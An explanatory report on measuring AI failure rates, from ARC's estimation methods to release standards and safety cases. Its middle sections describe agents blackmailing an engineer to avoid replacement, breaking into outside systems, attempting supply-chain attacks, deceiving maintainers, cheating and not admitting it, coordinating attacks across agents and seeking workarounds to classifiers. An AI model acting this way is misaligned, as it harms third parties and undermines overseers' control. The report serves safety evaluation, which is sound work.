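One simple way to estimate a model's failure rate from its internal activity is to describe the typical activity in each layer and use it to predict the activity in the next. The Alignment Research Center gives an example where this method fails. A network's first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer calculates the same function again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. But if the method can't model the function, it treats the answers as two independent coin flips and predicts that they match only half of the time. If a mismatch counted as a failure, the method would estimate a 50% failure rate when the true rate is zero.

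No efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every possible network, because the general problem is at least as hard as some famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The Alignment Research Center instead hopes for estimates that use all the information used to train the model. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a trained language model.

The experiments so far support the proposal only weakly. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the extrapolation from internal activity did better than ordinary sampling but worse than searching for failing inputs. Parulekar and Liu found results more favourable to methods that use internal activity, but they present harmful failures in deployed models only as a motivation for future work. Both papers used random inputs whose tokens were independent, unlike the words in a real prompt. They also counted only single-token outputs, and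 a developer could easily filter out a dangerous one. Real harm may take many steps, such as writing and carrying out a plan.

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report, describes how the Alignment Research Center turned to the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. It has since achieved this for one simple kind of network, which has random weights and connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The method, presented by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculates the average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. It does this from the weights, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks each layer's averages, how its units vary together and, in versions that need more computation, how far the activity departs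 from a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network with n units per layer, the best version of their method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, a demanding accuracy target and certain smooth functions inside the network. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. They also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another, so training against a calculated estimate works, at least in simple cases.

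This is good evidence that sampling isn't always the best way to estimate rare events. But the networks were untrained, so they couldn't contain learned failures. The proof covers the average error over random weights, and training gives weights a structure that could make the same approximations much less accurate. Success with bell-curve inputs also doesn't show that the method could handle real conversations, which no simple formula can describe.

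The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. Trained networks remain difficult even when they are tiny. The center's *AlgZoo* presents small trained models as challenging test cases for understanding networks fully. Its largest model has 1,408 parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B has nearly six million times as many.

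## What do staged tests and real incidents show about AI agents?

AI agents sometimes attack organisations or deceive people to finish a task, without being told to. Several tests in 2026 showed this, some by accident. Where testers counted runs, agents overstepped their limits in 0% to 48% of them, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. These figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the testers mostly set hard hacking tasks and switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

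### When the input is a whole environment

The input x in p(x) is a piece of text for a chatbot, but for an agent it is an environment, which includes the instructions, files, tools, network and anyone who answers the agent's messages. The agent changes this environment as it works, so two runs that start identically can soon diverge. We can still define p(x) as the share of runs from one starting environment in which the agent shows the behaviour, but finding the worst case requires searching through possible environments as well as prompts.

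One run also contains many actions. If each action independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, a run of ten actions fails 0.1% of the time, and a run of 1,000 actions fails 9.5% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. A failure rate for runs this long can't sensibly be compared with one for single chat responses.

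An agent can also do harm without an attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intentions because training gave it a subtly wrong goal. The survey argues that no test before release can detect such an agent, because by definition it behaves well in tests and misbehaves only in deployment. Real agents may not fit this definition. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, the agents misbehaved during tests.

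### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known staged test of agents is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study from June 2025, a series of stress tests in simulated companies (TechTalks, *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment*, 2025). Its most famous scenario developed from an earlier test of Claude Opus 4, which Willison recounts in a blog post also titled *Agentic Misalignment*. In that test, the model had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

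Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. Other scenarios gave models a reason to leak confidential documents. Anthropic said it had deliberately left the models few options besides failing or causing harm, and that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

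The 96% is an elicitation probability for one carefully built environment, which therefore counts as a triggering input at a threshold of one half. To get a failure rate, we would also need D(x), the share of real sessions that look like this one. If D(x) were one in a billion, the scenario would add about one case of blackmail per billion sessions. Milder versions of the same conflict are surely more common, but testing the extreme version doesn't show how models behave in them.

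In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, by comparing them with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The first two objections can also be raised against the blackmail test. A threatening email is a memorable anecdote, and the word "blackmail" suggests a motive, although the model may only have continued a story whose details all pointed towards one ending.

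The usual reply is that such a test shows what a model can do, and one clear case is enough for that. A company about to give a model access to its email needs to know that the model can produce a credible threat without being asked, whatever the explanation. This seems right, but it supports only the claim that a triggering input exists, and the criticism still applies to anyone who reads the 96% as a forecast.

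A more realistic test produced less alarming results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI lab, where sabotage could undermine safety research. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of another Claude model. The models, scenario and behaviour all differed from those in the blackmail study, so the better result could be due to newer models, a less coercive scenario, or the fact that sabotaging research is a less obvious move than using a secret the model has just been shown.

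Cheating, or pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, is much easier to provoke than blackmail. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The incidents of 2026 look more like cheating than like the blackmail scenario, because the agents were mostly trying to complete their assigned tasks and no one was threatening to replace them.

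### Ten runs out of 122

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. The report's figures imply this breakdown:

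| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

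The conditions were unusual, as AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but set no explicit rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

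The sample therefore represents highly capable models attempting a hard hacking task with open internet access and no filters. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

Even for this narrow setting, the 21% is uncertain. If the 43 Mythos runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 35%. But one agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and it left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs might have stayed within limits if the first one had. The evaluation also drew attention because something had gone wrong in it. Including AISI's earlier, seemingly uneventful evaluations would probably lower the rate, though AISI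 is now searching them for cases that were missed.

### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite orders

AISI then tested three OpenAI models in a simulated environment, where no live systems were at risk. It ran the test before GPT-6 Astra's release, again with the cyber classifiers off, and counted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

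Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked, so only Astra, which had the highest rate of attacks, gave a supervisor a chance to refuse. If an attentive human had answered, Astra's rate might have been much lower.

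AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have known it was in a simulation. This could make the measured rate too high as well as too low, because an agent that thinks no real person is involved may be more willing to attack.

Prohibiting internet use in the instructions made GPT-6 Astra about 30 times less likely to take unsanctioned action in another of AISI's pre-release tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra took such action in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it.

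OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI tested the models without the public product's safeguards, gave them difficult or impossible tasks, and counted how often they went beyond the targets they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. A customer who read only this result would conclude that Astra had solved the problem, although AISI's result suggested that Astra had made it several times worse.

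Both results can be right, because they concern different environments. OpenAI based its test on what it had learned from the break-in at Hugging Face described below, a known failure that it had strong reason to fix before releasing Astra. AISI's simulation centred on supply-chain attacks, and the most serious case in its July runs was also an attack of this kind. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

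In a test reported in December 2026, AISI told AI agents to take over a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Because the agents were following orders, the test measured their capability, not how often they attack without permission.

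AISI's test runs give some evidence of what an unsanctioned attack might achieve. The agents succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on the success rate at about 78%, but only under AISI's conditions. The safeguards and some of the network's defences were off, no security team was watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The agents also had no internet access, so they could not repeat what happened in July.

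### Incidents without a denominator

For other incidents, the public record includes the number of failures but no usable number of runs. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own cyber evaluations. A configuration mistake had left a third-party test environment connected to the internet. Without the number of runs, we can't tell whether the breach rate was closer to three in 100 or three in a million.

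The incidents also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Derek Johnson reports for CyberScoop that the security firm Irregular has described related incidents involving other labs in the same test environment. If one faulty environment exposed several companies' models, the cases share a cause. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation announced further cases on the same day as AISI. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to one environment, but these cases don't establish a failure rate either.

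In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. To calculate a failure rate from this incident, we would need to know how many agents were doing similar work with similar access.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

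OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and intended each one to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these joined the attack. This allows at least three different rates:

- If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them took part, and if it launched 90,000, 0.8% did. The exact number is not public.
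- Among agents that used the shared channel at any point, about 58% took part.
- At the peak, more than 90% of the agents then active on the channel were taking part.

The first rate comes closest to a failure rate for the whole experiment. The other two measure what agents did once they were in contact with agents that were already misbehaving.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of a very persistent research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The other 5%, about 35 agents, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product that was running without its cyber classifiers. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI hasn't published how many copies of each model it launched, so we can't calculate an attack rate for either one.

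The tasks contributed to this behavior. The task set's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. An impossible task can act as a triggering input, in the first section's sense, even though nobody designed it as an attack. Ordinary users also ask for impossible things by mistake, but nobody has published how often this happens with agents that have this much time, skill and network access.

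METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed that a grader would read their records to check for cheating, but OpenAI had no such grader in place. Confusion about the rules doesn't explain the attack, since agents joined it despite recognising that it was outside their task.

METR's evidence is much better for understanding the attack than for estimating its frequency. The roughly 1,300 transcripts came from searches for agents that had used the channel or shown signs of intrusion, so agents that behaved well are largely missing. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that it made errors and often described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

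### From a rate per run to a rate in deployment

To convert these test results into a failure rate for real use, we would have to weight the failure rate under each kind of condition by the share of real runs with that condition.

Combining Socket's two figures for Astra gives a rate of about 1.6% if nine runs in ten came with a rule against internet use, and about 10.9% if only one in ten did. These rates would apply only to agents doing the same hacking task with the same safeguards off. The tests don't give a rate for an agent tidying a spreadsheet with every safeguard on.

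In OpenAI's simulated coding work, which is closer to ordinary use, Astra received a serious flag in about one task in 1,600. The 12% rate in AISI's test is roughly 190 times higher. The two rates also cover different behaviours, so neither is a corrected version of the other.

Adjusting the failure rate by a single factor to account for the missing safeguards won't solve the problem either. Suppose classifiers block 99% of harmful actions. An agent that gives up after the first block will complete harmful actions 1/100 as often as it would without the classifiers. An agent that keeps trying will get through far more often, as persistent jailbreakers do. Some of the Hugging Face agents looked for workarounds when something stopped them.

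### When agents influence one another

The formula for aggregate risk also assumes that runs are independent, and in the Hugging Face incident they clearly weren't. After one agent made a breakthrough, participation among active agents on the channel rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR also sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent.

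An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an attack by itself, and if one does, each of the other agents on the same channel has a 60% chance of joining, which is close to the share that joined at Hugging Face.

| Agents sharing a channel | Chance that at least one starts an attack | Expected share of agents that attack |
|---|---|---|
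| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 38% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 60% |

The model and the task are the same in every row. A tester who ran 1,000 agents separately would see one attack on average and correctly report a rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 agents on one channel, the expected number of attacks is about 380. The chance of at least one attack is 63% in both cases, so the tester could not detect the difference from aggregate risk alone.

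Dependence between agents also makes a test with no failures less reassuring. If 1,000 connected agents all behave well, the rule of three doesn't give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, because it may be that no agent happened to start misbehaving that day. The developer has observed only one group, and would have to repeat the test with many separate groups to learn how often a group goes wrong. Developers also can't assume that agents are independent because they were designed to be, since about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

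## Which measure should decide whether a model is released?

The decision should rest mainly on whichever measure covers more of the expected harm. If a model's failures are common but cheap, that is its failure rate in ordinary use. If the model could help someone cause a disaster, it is the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. A developer can compare the two by adding them up:

expected harm = (ordinary queries × failure rate × average cost of a failure) + (attackers × each attacker's chance of success × cost of a success)

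Suppose a model makes a mistake costing the user $10 in one of every 100,000 answers. Over a billion answers, it makes 10,000 such mistakes, costing $100,000 in total. Suppose also that 50 able people want the model's help with an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 0.5, so the expected cost is $5 billion, or 50,000 times the cost of the ordinary mistakes. Replaying ordinary conversations would not reveal the risk of these attacks.

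The $5 billion figure includes separate damage for every successful attack. If a second attack would do no further damage, the expected cost is about $4 billion, because the chance of at least one success is about 40%. The calculation should also count only the harm that the release adds. If each attacker would have a 0.8% chance of success without the model, the release adds 0.2 percentage points to each attacker's chance and $1 billion to the total expected cost.

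The same calculation shows whether a safeguard is worthwhile. Suppose a filter halves the attackers' chances but wrongly refuses 500,000 of the billion queries, and each refusal costs a user $1. The filter costs users $500,000 and prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm. But if each attacker had only a one-in-a-billion chance with a weaker model, the expected harm from attacks would be $500, and the same filter would do more harm than good.

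Real developers can measure the failure rate fairly well, but they have to guess how many attackers there are, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. If all three guesses were ten times too high, the $5 billion would fall to $5 million. That is still 50 times the cost of the ordinary mistakes, so a very rough estimate can be enough to show which part matters more.

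### When average behaviour is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes in *Low stakes alignment* when a developer can safely focus on a model's average behaviour. He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot matter much, so that we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most damage that one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from its latest mistakes. The product ρk is roughly the damage that the system can do before retraining corrects it. If ρk is small compared with everything at stake, rare failures and changes in the inputs are tolerable, because the system behaves badly for a while and then adapts. Christiano argues that the total loss, compared with an aligned model,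 should then grow only with the square root of the number of decisions. After 100 times as many decisions, the average loss per decision would be a tenth as large. The mathematics behind this covers simpler models than neural networks, and he gives only informal reasons for expecting neural networks to do about as well.

The $10 mistake passes this test. If the developer needs a million answers to notice a problem and retrain the model, the loss is at most $10 million even if every answer is wrong. The $10 billion attack fails the test because a single success does all the damage before the developer can retrain the model. If the developer releases the model's weights, it can't retrain the copies that other people have downloaded, so k has no upper limit and even cheap failures can add up.

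Christiano warns that even when stakes are low, a situation could deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which humans understand. The measured failure rate might stay low because a grader that doesn't understand a step can't count it as a failure. The test also assumes that AI systems can't corrupt their own retraining or seize resources before people respond.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They aim for good average performance when no single action is catastrophic, and aim to avoid worst-case failures when one could be.

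### Four reasons to look at the worst case

Christiano has also argued for worst-case standards when a powerful system can quickly do irreversible damage, because a system that performs well on average on its training inputs may still fail badly on new inputs or with a small probability. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, adds that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. For a release decision, four concerns matter most, and each supports a different standard.

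| Concern | What the standard should require |
|---|---|
| One failure could do irreversible harm | A very low chance of even one such failure over the whole deployment |
| People are trying to cause failures | No success by skilled attackers with a realistic budget |
| Inputs will change after release | Acceptable failure rates on several plausible mixes of inputs, and quick correction |
| The model may misbehave after a particular cue | Evidence about how the model works inside, as well as how it behaves in tests |

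Irreversible harm calls for a strict limit on aggregate risk, but it doesn't by itself make the worst input important. If a model causes a disaster on one query in a trillion and receives a billion queries a day, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is about 31%, which is plainly too high. An input that would certainly cause a disaster but turns up once in 10²⁰ queries adds almost nothing to that risk, unless someone deliberately searches for it.

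Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail. Shlegeris rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small share of possible actions would be devastating, since an adversary selects exactly those actions. Blocking half of an attacker's methods may achieve very little if the other half still work. He contrasts this with training, which isn't aimed at producing a misaligned model. If half of the models that training might produce are aligned, the developer has a 50% chance of getting one, so the proportion of misaligned models matters. Ordinary users aren't searching for bad inputs either, so they encounter them only as often as they come up in normal use.

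The adversary may also be the model itself. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the actions proposed by an AI system that is working against them. The system will probably find a harmful action that they miss. The number of human attackers in the formula doesn't measure this risk.

Changes in the inputs are easier to handle. Christiano's retraining argument applies when failures do little harm. If they could do serious harm, a developer can test the model on several mixes of inputs, such as one with more requests in rare languages or one with more tool use, and judge it by its average performance on the worst mix. This is much easier than searching for the worst single input.

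A model that waits for a cue is the hardest case, because it can pass every test that lacks the cue. To illustrate the problem, Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures. Searching a thousand times longer would find only ten more, but a deployment with a thousand times more activity than the tests would encounter those ten as well. He sees some hope in looking inside the model. A model can pursue an unintended goal competently only if training has developed the abilities involved, so the relevant parts should be active on ordinary training data, where researchers might notice them. One respondent objected that such inspection makes a model safer but doesn't guarantee anything, since researchers can't be sure their tools reveal every possible failure.

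Some of Shlegeris's other reasons concern how to do research and don't justify a stricter release standard. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, even though they don't believe it, because a method that works under this assumption also works in easier conditions. Researchers may also choose to work on unusually bad scenarios because their work could make the most difference there. A release decision depends on when to believe that things will go badly, which Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with separating from when to focus on the cases where they do.

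Small risks can add up to a good reason for caution. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He thinks this is unlikely, but that there may be 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each of 100 independent scenarios had a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 9.5%.

### Must a model be safe on every input?

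One objection to a worst-case standard is that no useful model could meet it. A general assistant will probably always have some inputs that make it fail, and trying to remove them all makes it refuse more harmless requests. Testers may also spend months on inputs that nobody will ever send.

Joe Carlsmith states the opposing view precisely in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He calls a system "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would make it misbehave because of a problem with its objectives, and "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it will in fact receive would do so. He writes that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. A developer can achieve it by improving the system's objectives, restricting its inputs to those it handles well, or both. The more inputs the system handles well, the fewer restrictions the developer needs.

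But Carlsmith also gives reasons for wanting full alignment. It doesn't depend on predicting or controlling what the system will encounter. And if a system would harm people or seize power in some possible circumstances, he considers that at least a red flag about the project, even if those circumstances never arise.

His full standard is also less demanding than it sounds, because it covers only failures that come from the system's objectives. A fully aligned system can still make mistakes or be deceived, and it can shut down or ask a human when it meets something unfamiliar. Christiano similarly separates "benign" failures, in which a system is confused or an attacker exploits it, from "malign" ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. He thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, and he hopes for worst-case guarantees only against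 malign ones.

This makes the standard easier to meet, but it excludes most jailbreaks. A model that gives an attacker instructions for a weapon may only be confused about whom it is helping, but the harm to the victims is the same. For misuse, a developer therefore needs a limit on what attackers can achieve, whatever the cause of the failure.

Even the narrower goal has critics. One researcher replied to Shlegeris that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, and that methods based on realistic assumptions may keep working on much more capable systems. Someone replying to Christiano argued that the lack of a precise definition of bad behaviour is probably a deal-breaker for proving that a model never behaves badly. Christiano had already conceded in his post that it looks like a deal-breaker at first sight. He suggested some ways around it, such as using a slow but trusted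 model of the overseer's judgement as the definition, but found none of them satisfactory by itself.

Carlsmith is right that only the inputs a model receives can cause harm, but a developer doesn't know before release what those inputs will be. Those inputs also depend on the model's weaknesses, since people will send a string like Model B's once they learn that it works. A standard based on realistic inputs therefore has to include every input that attackers could plausibly find, but it can leave out strings that would take longer than the age of the universe to discover.

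### What critical software shows about testing

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to show that disasters are extremely unlikely. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

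Testing can't confirm a rate this low in any reasonable time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

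Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer and helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier tests are weaker evidence about the repaired program, and the same is true for a model retrained after red-teaming.

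A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule of three turns a clean test into an upper bound on the failure rate, while Littlewood and Strigini calculate how long the good record is likely to last. For someone with no other information, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another t hours:

chance of no failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Similar reasoning applies to a company's track record. If all of its n earlier products succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successful releases the next still has an 8% chance of failure. Even this estimate holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model with new abilities.

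Engineers also use backups, but backups often fail together. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version.

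When an AI product combines a model's own refusals with a separate filter, its failure rate depends on whether the two fail on the same attacks. If the model fails to refuse 1% of attacks and the filter misses 1%, one attack in 10,000 gets through when the failures are independent, but one in 100 gets through when both fail on the same attacks. Attackers look for the attacks that get past both. A developer has to attack the combined system to learn its real failure rate.

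AI developers have an advantage because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete Butler and Finelli's 10¹⁰ hours in about 14 months. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that once faster computers make huge tests possible, doubts about the test itself limit what it can show, including doubts about whether the program that checks the answers is trustworthy. For language models, this program is the grader, and its false alarms can outnumber real failures long before the failure rate falls to one in a billion.

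### What engineers add to testing

Tests alone can't support such strong claims, so engineers add evidence from the design. They keep critical parts simple, change proven products in small steps and use mathematical proofs. Each of these methods helps less with a language model. Developers don't write its billions of parameters by hand, and a new version may differ from the last in ways nobody planned. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proofs are practical only if engineers design a system to suit them. A proof also applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality, and nobody has a complete formal description of harm.

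Separate safety mechanisms transfer better to AI. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more protection has to get it from other safeguards. The developer of an AI agent can likewise limit its spending, restrict its access to other systems and require human approval for irreversible actions. These measures make failures less harmful as well as less likely, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the model almost never fails.

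Regulators don't agree on what to do when nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini discuss aviation guidelines that set no numerical target for software errors and prescribe good practice instead. They object that following good practice falls far short of showing that a product meets the requirement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, another safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

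### Combining the measures in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some regulators and buyers ask for one instead of prescribing methods. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, has asked its suppliers for "software reliability cases".

In a safety case for an AI model, the developer can use both measures to argue that each part of the expected harm is acceptably low. For ordinary use, the developer would estimate how often each kind of failure occurs in realistic traffic and how much harm it would do. For misuse, the developer would combine red-teaming results with estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much the model would help them. If the model might be hiding its aims, the developer would need a third argument, because neither measure covers that risk.

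The case also has to include the chance that its assumptions are wrong. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that if they were rewriting their earlier paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on confidence. Suppose red-teamers estimate that each of the 50 attackers in the first example has only a 0.01% chance of success. The expected harm is then $50 million. But if there is also a 5% chance that they missed a method that would give each attacker a 20% chance, the expected harm is about $5 billion again, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a missed method. Making the measured chance of success ten times lower would reduce the expected harm by about $43 million, while halving the chance of a missed method would reduce it by about $2.5 billion.

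A developer in this position gains more from adding a second team with different methods than from giving the first team more hours. It can also release the model to a small group, watch for new attacks and keep the ability to withdraw it, none of which is possible once the weights are public. If too much doubt remains, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest options. The developer can hold the system back, or society can accept a less strict requirement, at least early in the system's life. They regard the second as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by claiming more than their evidence shows.

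## How do developers report the two measures, and how should the figures be read?

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has published an attack success rate of 8.5% and a serious misbehaviour rate of 0.063% on replayed coding work. The 135-fold difference means very little because the two tests used different inputs, counted different failures and gave the model different numbers of chances to fail. Most published figures need the same care, because developers choose their own tests and often report a headline figure without the number of attempts, the safeguards or the sample size.

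### GPT-6 Astra

The 8.5% comes from Gray Swan, the security firm mentioned earlier, which tested Astra with its safeguards on. It used 1,810 prompt-injection attacks selected from its competitions, each of which hid instructions in material that an agent might read while coding, using a computer or calling tools. OpenAI reports that in 8.5% of scenarios, on average, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no margin of error and doesn't say how many scenarios the attacks covered or who graded the results. The attacks were also a fixed set, so someone who adapted them to Astra might succeed more often.

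A second adversarial test has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI tested Astra without the product's filters, using a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of those about high-risk biology, with a 95% confidence interval of 95.6% to 98.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%, but the attackers had aimed at models like it. To check that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in training. But it published only a combined score, and a separate score for the unfamiliar half would have been much better evidence. It also doesn't state the number of prompts, though the width of the intervals suggests roughly 350 to 400 in each category.

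The figure closest to ordinary use is Astra's 0.063% from the replayed coding tasks, or 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks. OpenAI published both counts, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.043% to 0.088%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released the same month, received 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks, or 0.083%. This rate is within Astra's interval, so these counts don't show which model is safer.

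The grader was another model that read Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the 34 flags people confirmed, or how many serious failures the grader missed.

### Claude and Gemini

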